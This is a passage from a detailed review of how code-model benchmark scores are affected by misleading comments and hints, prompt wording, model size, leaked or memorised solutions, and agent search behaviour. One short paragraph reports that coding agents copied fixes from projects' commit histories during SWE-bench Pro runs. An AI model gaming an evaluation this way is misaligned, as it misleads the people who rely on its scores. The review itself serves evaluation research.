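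| Smaller → larger model | CRUXEval, points lost | CRUXEval, odds multiplied by | LiveCodeBench, points lost | LiveCodeBench, odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → 405B | 8.5 → 12.5 | 0.67 → 0.60 | 6.8 → 8.6 | 0.73 → 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → 72B | 16.4 → 14.0 | 0.48 → 0.57 | 12.8 → 13.9 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 16.0 → 10.7 | 0.53 → 0.62 | 17.0 → 18.3 | 0.50 → 0.47 |
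| Claude 3.5 Haiku → Sonnet | 13.8 → 10.5 | 0.57 → 0.62 | 21.5 → 25.2 | 0.42 → 0.34 |

On CRUXEval, the larger model did better by both measures in every family except Llama. On LiveCodeBench, the larger model lost more points in all four families, likely because of the benchmark's descriptive names. Placeholders alone lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's LiveCodeBench score by 16.8 points and Haiku's by 9.3. A better model may make more use of good names and so lose more when they are removed. It may also remember LeetCode's published solutions better, and these tests cannot separate the two effects.

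Larger models had a clearer advantage when the code contained false comments. On CRUXEval, these comments lowered the score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by 25.1 points and that of the 72-billion-parameter model by 10.2, with the intermediate sizes falling in between. When Lam and colleagues added the comments gradually, the smaller Qwen models deteriorated faster. On LiveCodeBench, the smallest model lost 15.9 points and the largest lost 7.0, but the two intermediate sizes lost about 20 each.

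Larger models were evidently better at dismissing obviously wrong comments, but when they had to answer at once, plausible false hints misled them about as often as they misled smaller models. On LiveCodeBench, these hints lowered the smallest Qwen model's score by 23.0 points and the largest's by 22.3. The Llama models lost between 13.0 and 14.5 points at every size, and Haiku and Sonnet lost 31.0 and 32.1.

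The effect of misleading cues also depends on the task. Lam and colleagues tested input prediction, where the model has to find an input that produces a given output. On this task, false comments and `print` lines did no harm on average, and the comments raised scores by about 4%. Many inputs are usually acceptable, and a misleading message sometimes led the model to a simple one that happened to work. Relying on a surface cue can therefore raise a model's score.

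### Size and sensitivity to wording

Of three sets of results on rewording, one shows sensitivity falling steadily as models get larger, one shows no steady pattern, and one shows a slight rise. All three could be correct because they measure such different things.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported the fall in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, a study of 50 open models that examined both the models' answers and how they reached them. They define an interaction as the effect that a group of words has only when all of them are present. In "He is a green hand", "green" and "hand" together push a model towards the meaning "beginner", which neither word does alone. To find these effects, the researchers masked every combination of words in a question and recorded the log-odds of the right answer each time.

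They then changed minor details of the prompt template, such as capital letters and separators, and compared the strength of each important interaction before (*a*) and after (*b*):

$$\frac{|a-b|}{\left(|a|+|b|\right)/2}$$

The result is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the effect disappears or reverses. A model's sensitivity is the average result over all important interactions, questions and pairs of templates. Within each series, larger models were less sensitive. The main tests used multiple-choice questions, but open-ended tasks and real paraphrases showed the same trend.

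Even the steadiest model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27 on this scale, which is the score an interaction would get if it shrank to 22% of its former strength. Most of this instability doesn't show in the model's answers. When an answer stayed the same, 60 to 80% of the important interactions still changed sign or at least doubled or halved. Models with lower scores also gave more consistent answers, so the measure does track behaviour to some extent. But lower internal instability doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, and none of the benchmarks was about code.

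Increasing model size mainly stabilised interactions among a few words. Interactions involving more than two thirds of the words were about as unstable in large models as in small ones. If the same holds for code, it could matter a good deal, because a program's output often depends on many of its parts at once.

In *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. They had a language model rewrite each problem description as if by programmers with various moods and personalities. A frustrated programmer might write "I'm stuck on this recursive problem", while a calm one would state the requirement formally. The rewrites kept the function's name and types. Each problem had 90 versions, for a total of 14,760, and each model attempted every version 16 times. Stability was 1 minus the average absolute change in a model's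 score on a problem, where the score gave more weight to programs to which the model assigned higher probability.

One of the smallest models, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, was the most stable of those the paper singles out. It scored 0.646 for stability, compared with 0.542 for CodeLlama-34B and 0.403 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which solved 82% of the problems. The paper describes the stability scale as running from 0 to 1, but the printed formula has a maximum of 0.67. If the stability values come from that formula, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score moved by only about 3 points on a typical problem, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's by about 40.

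This kind of stability can be worthless, because a model that fails every problem under every wording gets a perfect score. The weakest of the 14 models solved only 2.9% of the problems. The score also uses absolute changes, which never cancel out, so a model whose results vary from run to run looks sensitive to wording even if the wording has no effect. The Qwen models other than Qwen2.5-Coder had also been trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek model (distillation), which may have affected small and large models differently. The study is reasonable evidence that stability and ability are separate, but weak evidence about the effect of scale.

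*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis that cites 2024 work by Cao and colleagues, reports that the standard deviation of performance across prompts rose slightly with size in Meta's Llama 2 chat models, from 0.133 at 7 billion parameters to 0.156 at 70 billion. Average performance also rose. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and about 45 percentage points more with its best.

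Standard deviation is also biased, because scores cannot vary much when nearly all of them are close to 0 or 100%. A model that improves from poor to middling therefore has more room to vary, which alone could explain the increase from 0.133 to 0.156. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and these results are again for general tasks, not code.

Sadrieh's own experiments show why a benchmark average can miss the problem. In four models, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from how particular wordings interacted with particular examples. A wording that helps on one question may hurt on the next, so the effects can cancel out and leave the total score almost unchanged. Qin and colleagues and Ma and colleagues detect such changes because they compare wordings question by question.

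### Reasoning before answering

Writing out the steps first reduced the losses in CodeCrash for most models. Across all 17 models, the weighted average of relative losses fell from 23.2% to 13.7%. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the later NeurIPS version with a new subtitle, gives 23.2% and 13.8%.

| Change | Relative loss, answering at once | Relative loss, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
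| All three rewrites | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| False comments | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| False `print` lines | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| A false hint | 19.7% | 6.2% |

Hints lost most of their effect, presumably because a model that works through a program gets its own result to compare with the hint's claim. The `print` lines remained harmful because the models tended to work through them along with the rest of the program and treat their text as informative.

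Larger models generally gained more from reasoning. The average loss of the largest Qwen2.5 model fell from 23.2% to 10.6%, and GPT-4o's fell from 18.1% to 4.2%. Llama 3.1 8B's only fell from 22.9% to 20.0%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did slightly worse with reasoning than without. There were exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-7B, whose loss fell by almost half. But a test that makes every model answer without reasoning first will tend to understate the benefit of size.

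The choice of measure matters here as well. With reasoning, GPT-4o's original score rose from 68.8% to 91.8%, and its relative loss from the three rewrites fell from 19.7% to 4.9%. But the rewrites multiplied its odds of a correct answer by 0.56 without reasoning and by 0.61 with it, so reasoning barely helped by this measure. For the false hint, this multiplier rose from 0.67 to 0.86, so reasoning helped against hints by either measure. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes on the rewritten code when it reasoned first, but even with reasoning, the rewrites increased its mistakes by about half, from 8.2% of questions to 12.7%.

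Lam and colleagues also told three models to ignore comments and anything else that was not code. Without reasoning, this barely helped. DeepSeek-V3 scored 67.8% on LiveCodeBench without false comments and 39.7% with them, and the instruction raised the lower score only to 41.8%. With reasoning, the same instruction raised its score with false comments from 70.2% to 82.1%, still 10 points below its score with reasoning on clean code. The model apparently had to work through the code before it could follow the instruction.

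Reasoning models did better still. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B all scored above 93% on the original programs, and none lost more than 2 points from the three rewrites together. False hints affected them to different degrees. The table shows the results on LiveCodeBench, where o3-mini ran once with a low reasoning setting and once with a high one.

| Model | Original score | Lost to false comments | Lost to a false hint | Average reasoning tokens, original → hint |
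|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 98.96% | 12.3 | 19.6 | 240 → 330 |
| o3-mini, high | 100% | 5.6 | 28.4 | 1,084 → 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.79% | 2.7 | 0.6 | 906 → 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 98.96% | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1,518 → 3,713 |

The two rows for o3-mini compare the same model with different amounts of test-time compute. More reasoning halved the harm from comments but increased the harm from hints. The model's longest answers reached the 20,000-token limit, which may have caused some of the extra failures, but this is unlikely to explain 28 points when the average answer was below 4,000 tokens. R1 and QwQ-32B also wrote far more when given a hint and nearly always got the answer right, so long reasoning was not harmful in general.

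QwQ-32B produced more than 32,000 tokens on 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions. In slides about the work, Lam and colleagues trace one of these cases. The model worked out the correct answer, −1, but then went back to the comment giving 12. It tried to justify the 12, could not reconcile the two numbers, and ended up repeating "Hmm" thousands of times. A failure this rare hardly changes the average score, but it wastes a lot of computation.

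Similar failures occur outside code. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* presents tasks on which leading reasoning models become less accurate as they reason for longer. The tasks include counting questions with irrelevant details, predictions from data with misleading features, and puzzles with many constraints. In the first two, as with the hints, irrelevant material in the prompt distracts the model.

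### Ceilings and other differences between models

*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated four of the CodeCrash changes on newer models, using fresh problems from two programming practice sites and masking the function names. The models it tested include the strongest given this kind of test in any of these studies. Changes in score are relative to the original score.

| Model | Original score | Average change | With false comments |
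|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | −1.0% | −0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1% | −2.8% | −2.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.6% | −4.0% | −4.9% |
| o4-mini | 99.0% | −5.6% | −13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.7% | −6.5% | −2.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.6% | −12.3% | −27.6% |
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 73.1% | −20.7% | −21.1% |
| GPT-4.1, answering at once | 78.8% | −22.9% | −30.5% |
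| DeepSeek-V3, answering at once | 72.6% | −28.3% | −31.1% |

Gao and colleagues write that all models deteriorated substantially, but their figures for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contradict this. The published scores are consistent with a test of 208 questions, so each question is worth about half a point, and GPT-5's score never differed from the original by more than one question.

A model that scores 99.5% on the original questions and stays there when they are altered has answered the altered questions correctly, which a ceiling effect cannot explain. But a score near 100% doesn't show how close the model came to failing. Two models might both score 99% on these short programs, and one model's score might fall much further on longer, harder programs. To compare them, researchers would need questions that the better model answers correctly perhaps two thirds of the time.

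Qwen3-235B did much worse than the smaller Qwen3-32B, and nearly all of the difference came from false comments and `print` lines. The comments lowered its score by about 27 points, or 56 of 208 questions, which is far too large a drop to be chance. This looks like inverse scaling, but the models' different designs could also explain it. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token, while Qwen3-32B uses all of its parameters. Qwen3-235B therefore does less computation per token, despite being larger overall. Qin and colleagues found mixture-of-experts models more sensitive to prompts than ordinary ones, even when both used a similar number of parameters per token. They suggest that a small change in the prompt may send the text through different parts of the network.

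GPT-4o is presumably larger than GPT-4o mini, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet larger than Haiku, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much or how else the models differ. Default settings can also make a comparison misleading, as they probably did for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Nano.

Models of the same size can differ widely. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, so they have the same number of parameters. R1, which reasons before answering, saw its score fall by 2.8% on average, while the score of V3, which answers immediately, fell by 28.3%. GPT-4.1 is newer than GPT-4o and started with a higher score, but its score fell slightly more.

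Meta released Llama 3.3 70B after Llama 3.1 70B and trained it differently, but kept the same number of parameters. When the models reasoned before answering, Llama 3.1 70B lost 19.2% on CodeCrash's weighted average, Llama 3.1 405B lost 11.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B lost 8.7%. The change in training therefore reduced the loss more than making the model almost six times as large did.

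## Memorised solutions and leaked benchmarks

A model that has seen a benchmark's answers can score well without working anything out, so disrupted recall could instead explain several of the drops described so far, including GPT-5.2's on CRUXEval. To show that memory inflated a score, researchers must show that the benchmark was in the training data, that the model retained it, and that what it retained helped. A model can train on a solution and forget it, or remember a fix it could have worked out anyway. Most studies establish only one or two of the three conditions.

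### Searching the training data

The most direct way to detect a leaked benchmark is to search the training data for it, but outsiders can do this only when a model's makers publish that data. The search usually looks for identical strings, such as a run of 13 matching words, so it misses reworded problems.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for duplicates in meaning between test problems and the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A training example counted as a duplicate if it posed the same task as a test problem or a more general version of it, or if it supplied the insight needed to solve it. The search covered about 260 gigabytes of text, made up of a 1% sample of the data from the first phase of training and all the data from the later phases.

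They converted every training text and test problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each test problem, they took 100 of the closest matches in each part of the data. They used a language model to judge whether each match was a real duplicate, and a stronger model to recheck the matches the first one accepted.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Together, the filters that AI companies use to clean their data removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates.

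The share of problems with at least one duplicate is easy to inflate, because each problem has hundreds of chances to match. If the judges wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated texts, 63% of problems would have a false match among 100 candidates. In a check against 190 hand-labelled pairs, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, so the accuracy of the share depends heavily on the second judge. False matches hardly affect the MBPP figure, since about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain, because only 28.4% of problems had a duplicate as their closest match. Other errors could make the figures too low, since the first judge missed 30% of one class of CodeForces duplicates and most of the early training data was never searched.

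Some of these duplicates are hardly leaks. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the matching training example is a different function that does the same thing. A model that learned from this example has learned a standard technique that programmers need, even if the overlap makes MBPP a poor test of new problems. Searches can also find benchmark problems that were included in training data by mistake. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, and the Olmo team has since removed them.

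Finding a duplicate of a benchmark problem in the training data does not show that it helped the model solve the problem. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan in which models did much better on the HumanEval and MBPP problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. The gap ranged from 32 to 62.5%. But common problems also tend to be easy, so a model that had memorised none of them would show a gap as well. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates.

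### Training on near-duplicates

An experiment can separate the effect of training on a duplicate from the ease of the problem. Spiesberger and colleagues split MBPP in half, trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on copies or reworked versions of one half, and tested it on both halves and on HumanEval. In another run, they trained it on non-duplicate texts with similar embeddings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

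| Training examples | MBPP, duplicated half | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Near-duplicates in meaning | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Exact copies helped almost only on the copied problems, which is ordinary memorisation. Near-duplicates helped less on those problems but raised the score on the other half of the problems by 7.2 points. Each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so that gain could be due to chance.

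"Shallow generalisation" in the paper's title means that training on duplicates of some problems improves scores on the rest of the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. The code results do not fit this description, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge. Training on near-duplicates of MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than it raised any MBPP score, so the model may have become better at short Python problems in general.

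Their main evidence comes from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. They trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples, including four near-duplicates of each puzzle in one half of MuSR. On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference came from the clean model getting worse during training.

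The estimated natural duplication rate of four per 10,000 came from MBPP, whose exercises are unusually common. MuSR itself had no duplicates in the data searched. Duplicating 125 puzzles at once also made 5% of the training examples near-duplicates of a single benchmark. The experiment shows that contamination at this level can inflate a reasoning score without any exact copies, but it is weaker evidence about how much contamination has inflated the scores of code models.

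### When leakage does not raise scores

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Contamination Means Overestimation?* which parts of a test have to leak to inflate a model's score. The training data might contain only the inputs, only the outputs, both separately, or both as pairs. A function and its unit tests, for example, are often in different files, so a model may train on both without learning that they belong together.

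They trained two small models from scratch, RoBERTa with 125 million parameters and GPT-2 with 150 million, and put test material into the training data in each of the four ways. The tasks were translating code between languages, writing code from a description and summarising code. After fine-tuning, the usual further training on examples of the task, none of the leaks made a significant difference, even when inputs and outputs had leaked together. Without fine-tuning, the leak did matter for GPT-2, whose score for writing code was 14 to 85% higher than an uncontaminated model's on one measure of similarity to the reference answer. Extensive fine-tuning apparently overwrote what the model had memorised or made it irrelevant.

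Retraining LLaMA (33 billion parameters) and StarCoder (15.5 billion) was too expensive, so Yang and colleagues built tests from the models' published training data and compared scores on them with scores on altered versions. Scores rose only when a test's input and output had appeared together in the training data. The relative increase was 6 to 22% for writing code and 7 to 18% for summaries.

This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with small models. The altered versions were new to the large models, but they also had different surface cues, so a model that relied on those cues would lose accuracy even if it had not memorised the originals. The measures also score answers by their resemblance to a reference text, so a memorised answer scores very well while an equally correct program written another way does not. A benchmark scored by running tests might show a smaller effect.

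If the finding holds for newer models, training on pages that link a bug report to its fix should inflate a score more than training on the project's code alone. GitHub has many such pages, which is one reason to worry about SWE-bench in particular.

### Comparing old problems with new ones

Researchers who cannot inspect a model's training data can compare its scores on problems published before and after the training cutoff. LiveCodeBench records each problem's publication date for this purpose. A sudden drop in scores at the cutoff suggests that the training data included the earlier problems.

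Newer problems may also be harder, and a second model with a later training cutoff can help check for this. Suppose one model scores 60% on older problems and 45% on newer ones, while a similar model that could have trained on both sets scores 62% and 58%. The newer problems are then probably about 4 points harder, and the first model's exposure to the older problems in training could account for the other 11 points of its 15-point drop.

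Comparing scores on problems published before and after a model's training cutoff can miss leaks in two ways. The stated cutoff may not cover data added late in training, so a "new" problem may have been in the training data. And if the new problems closely resemble old ones, scores will not fall at the cutoff however much the model relies on memorised solutions.

### Asking for what the prompt leaves out

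*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested models for memorisation by giving them only the text of a bug report and the name of the project, then asking which file needed fixing. An answer was correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file changed in the real fix. Projects in SWE-bench Verified have more than 760 Python files on average, so random guessing would almost never work.

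The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53% on 245 similar tasks from seven popular projects outside the benchmark, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. In a second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and asked the models to recreate them from the bug report and the rest of the file. Up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the models' answers matched the real code on SWE-bench, compared with up to 18% on other benchmarks.

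A model can name the correct file path without having memorised the fix. One bug report in the benchmark includes sample code that calls the affected class as `linear_model.RidgeClassifierCV`, which nearly reveals the file's location. Liang and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy without reports that contain file paths or import statements, but a class name alone can be enough for someone who knows the project. An experienced scikit-learn contributor would probably pass this test too, using knowledge that is useful for real work.

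The lower score on other popular projects suggests that general familiarity is not the full explanation, though some projects have more predictable layouts than others. The best way to separate memory of particular bugs from knowledge of a project is to compare scores on older and newer bugs in the same project.

Some benchmark prompts contain the answer. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches that a GPT-4 agent wrote for SWE-bench tasks. In 32.67% of cases, the bug report included the complete solution, so a model could score well on those tasks by copying it, without programming skill or memorisation.

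Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to elicit memorised content gradually. Human experts split each SWE-bench Verified report into pieces and showed them to a model one at a time, starting with the most general. After each piece, they checked whether the model had produced correct details that were not yet in the prompt. Every model they tested did so on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it reproduced parts of the actual patch or its tests.

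The 65% includes cases where a model named only a file or function affected by the bug, which it could have inferred from partial information. Recall of the patch itself is harder to explain by inference, so 18% is the better guide to how often a model remembered the solution. The experiment had no control group of new bugs to show how often models guess correctly.

Tests like these can detect memorisation but cannot rule it out, because a model that fails to reproduce a fix on request may still be influenced by it when given the surrounding code.

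### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of unfair tests and leaked solutions. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of those tasks.

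In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug in a function, but the original change fixed three, and the tests checked all of them. The engineers reviewed only tasks that o3 struggled with, so the rate of flawed tasks across the whole benchmark is probably much lower. The flawed tasks they found make up about 16% of the benchmark.

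Leaked information helps a model more when the tests check for details missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which was not in the description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model working only from the description would probably have failed. However, an experienced Django developer might have known the same thing, so the reasoning could reflect knowledge of Django's history rather than memorisation of the benchmark.

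For more direct evidence, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task. GPT-5 knew the solutions and had 15 turns to vary its approach. One judge model graded how much new detail each reply contained, and a second checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced specific details:

- GPT-5.2 recalled the exact code of a fix from a fragment of the task description and the task's ID.
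- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method behind another fix and quoted a code comment word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the fix from the task's ID alone.

These examples leave little doubt that all three models had seen some of the solutions. But the examples came from persistent questioning, and in an ordinary benchmark run a model is not given a task's ID or asked for its patch. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but does not estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

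The same questioning produced fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete patch. OpenAI later withdrew its support for that benchmark because of broken tasks, not leaks, but leaks have become a concern there too. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-bench Pro score, and that Anthropic said in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some problems in both benchmarks.

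Agents can also find an answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. Such copying inflates a score without memorisation, so searching the training data would not detect it.

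### Fragile answers

If a model has memorised an answer to one exact prompt, a small change to the prompt may make it fail suddenly, while a model that understands the task should get worse only gradually. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, used this idea to test eight open models on 19 benchmarks. They altered each task at five increasing levels, by paraphrasing descriptions more heavily or renaming more of the variables, and collected three answers at each level. If $m_j$ is the average performance at level $j$, with the original task at level 0, then

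$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_j\,(m_j - m_{j+1})$$

The result is the largest drop between one level and the next. Random noise inflates it, because the largest of five differences is usually positive even when the alterations have no effect.

Most models had a sensitivity below 0.4 on tasks that involved writing code. StarCoder reached about 0.8 on APPS, a large collection of programming problems that was in its training data, so the method appears to have worked in that case. StarCoder was also trained on CodeContests, but its sensitivity stood out only on APPS. Either the model had not memorised the CodeContests problems, or the test failed to detect that it had.

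Sensitivity was low on two benchmarks that researchers had long suspected of leaking. It was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on the other repair benchmarks. On CVEFixes, which contains security flaws and their fixes, it was below 0.1 for every model. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns from this material, or may have seen so many copies of it that they still recognise it after small changes. Sensitivity can also be low because a model does badly on the original task and has little performance to lose.

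High sensitivity is ambiguous too, since a model may fail an altered task because it knows too little about the subject. More fundamentally, researchers also rename variables to measure reliance on surface cues, so a drop in score alone cannot show whether the model had used the old names to understand the code or to recall a solution.

When a model scores lower on rewritten tasks, the rewriting may have removed familiar material or made the tasks harder. Making the same changes to tasks that the model cannot have seen helps to show which. When Chen, Yang and colleagues rewrote the projects in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini's resolve rate fell from 46.8% to 35.6%. On 110 tasks created after the model's release, the same changes left its resolve rate at 17.27%. This suggests that familiarity caused much of the first drop. However, the model solved only about 19 of the newer tasks, so the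 same relative loss would have been four or five tasks, too few for a firm conclusion. The model could also have been familiar with the projects in general rather than with the solutions.

### Memorisation and model size

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues gave models of different sizes from one family the openings of passages from their training data and checked whether they continued them word for word. The share of passages reproduced rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. It also rose with the number of copies of a passage in the training data and the length of the opening. A model of similar size trained on different data completed far fewer of the passages, so larger models' greater ability to guess predictable text does not fully explain the result.

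The evidence for code is less consistent. Yang and colleagues found greater inflation in the small GPT-2 than in either large model, so even a small model can benefit from a leak. But they had deliberately planted the test material in GPT-2's training data, and they measured the large models differently. Djiré and colleagues tested models of 7 to 33 billion parameters and found very different sensitivities among models of similar size, such as StarCoder and CodeLlama, which they attribute to differences in design and training. Neither study compared several sizes from one family, which would be needed to isolate the effect of scale.

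If Carlini and colleagues' result carries over to code, scores on familiar tasks overstate the ability of larger models more than that of smaller ones. Memorisation would then also be a more likely explanation for the larger models' bigger drops in score after renaming on LiveCodeBench. Tests on new problems avoid this difficulty, as long as the problems are new in substance.

### Unfamiliar rules and rare languages

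Changing the rules of a familiar task also makes memory less useful. Python counts positions from 0, so `"cat"[1]` is `"a"`. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues told models to assume a version of Python that counts from 1, where the same expression gives `"c"`. GPT-4 and other models of the time did clearly worse under this rule than in ordinary Python, although the programs were no more complicated.

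The prompt stated the new rule, so a wrong answer could not be a reasonable reading of an ambiguous request. Wu and colleagues separately checked whether the models had understood the rule. Still, applying an unfamiliar rule takes more care than applying a familiar one, and people who switch between programming languages make the same mistake. The models were also several generations older than today's and had no training in long reasoning. In later tests, such training helped a great deal with misleading hints.

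*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) planted bugs in working programs and told models to change as little as possible. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests 76% of the time, but only about 40% of its edits were necessary, and models often rewrote much of the program. A model might do this because it remembers the original solution, or because it is more practised at writing code than at repairing it.

Rare programming languages seem to offer a cleaner test because few solutions in them exist to memorise, but a low score may only reflect the model's unfamiliarity with the language. Yang and colleagues mention ArkTS, a language for building apps on Huawei's HarmonyOS, which may be scarce in a model's training data even if Java is plentiful. A good Java programmer who had never used ArkTS would also fail to write it from memory, but that would not show a superficial understanding of Java.

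Researchers could put the language's manual in the prompt to test whether a model fails because it doesn't know the language or because it relies on familiar patterns. If the score then rises sharply, the model mainly lacked knowledge. If the model keeps writing Java constructs that the manual rules out, reliance on familiar patterns is the more likely cause. Letting the model run its programs would instead test whether it can find and correct its own mistakes, so a high score with tools would not show that it knew the language at the start.

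Definitions allow a similar test in plain English. A model might accept a slightly altered definition because it resembles one the model knows. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard, altered each by removing a phrase or replacing some of its words, and asked models whether each version was correct.

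| Model | Accepted, correct definitions | Accepted, altered definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 74.6% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.2% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 16.3% | 3.8% |

The expected failure was rare except in Opus 4.6. Most models rejected nearly all the altered definitions, but they also rejected most of the correct ones. The average of the success rates on the two sets was 69% for Opus 4.6 and 56% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, while guessing would give 50%. By that measure, Opus 4.6 was the best at telling altered definitions from correct ones, even though it accepted the most altered ones. The published prompt has a place for the definition but none for the term it defines. If the models never saw the term, that would help explain why they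 rejected so many definitions.

Some individual answers show models substituting memorised text for the text they were given. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inactive "until a failure occurs in a primary element". Ejaz and colleagues removed "in a primary element". GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted the shortened version, and its explanation still described the failure of a primary element. Opus 4.6 similarly restored a missing phrase about main memory in another definition. Ejaz and colleagues found 78 altered definitions that both reasoning models accepted and at least one of the other models rejected. But the other models also rejected most of the correct definitions, so their rejections are poor evidence that they had detected what was missing.

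## Coding agents in rewritten repositories

A coding agent may take dozens of steps through a project of hundreds of files before it submits a patch. These steps could make surface cues matter less than in single-answer tests, because an agent that misreads a function can run it and see the mistake. They could also make surface cues matter more, because agents often find the faulty code by searching the project for words from the bug report, and after one bad search an agent can spend its next steps on the wrong file.

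### Checking and searching

Running code seems to help agents less than one might expect. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two commercial agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 200 SWE-bench tasks under several sets of rules. Under the strictest rules, which banned running the project's code, the agents' resolve rate was 1.25 percentage points lower than with unlimited runs, a difference that could be chance. They still edited a correct file more than 95% of the time without running anything. When the agents did run code, 81 to 100% of their failed patches had passed their own checks. An agent that misunderstands a task can easily write a test that contains the same misunderstanding.

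Better tests would help more. In *ExecCritic* (2026), feedback from generated tests raised GPT-5.6's resolve rate from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Feedback from the benchmark's own hidden tests raised the Pro resolve rate to 73.4%.

Some evidence also supports the worry about keyword search. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization*, point out that bug reports usually contain error traces, class names or pieces of code, so a tool can find the right place by matching words. They wrote 25 queries without such names, such as a request for every non-constructor function with more than 15 parameters, and leading search tools did far worse on them. Bug reports seldom look like this, so the queries show what the tools depend on but not how often they would fail in practice. *SweRank+* (2025) found that,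 for real bug reports, the code is generally easier to locate when it shares more words with the report.

### Fourteen rewrites and two scaffolds

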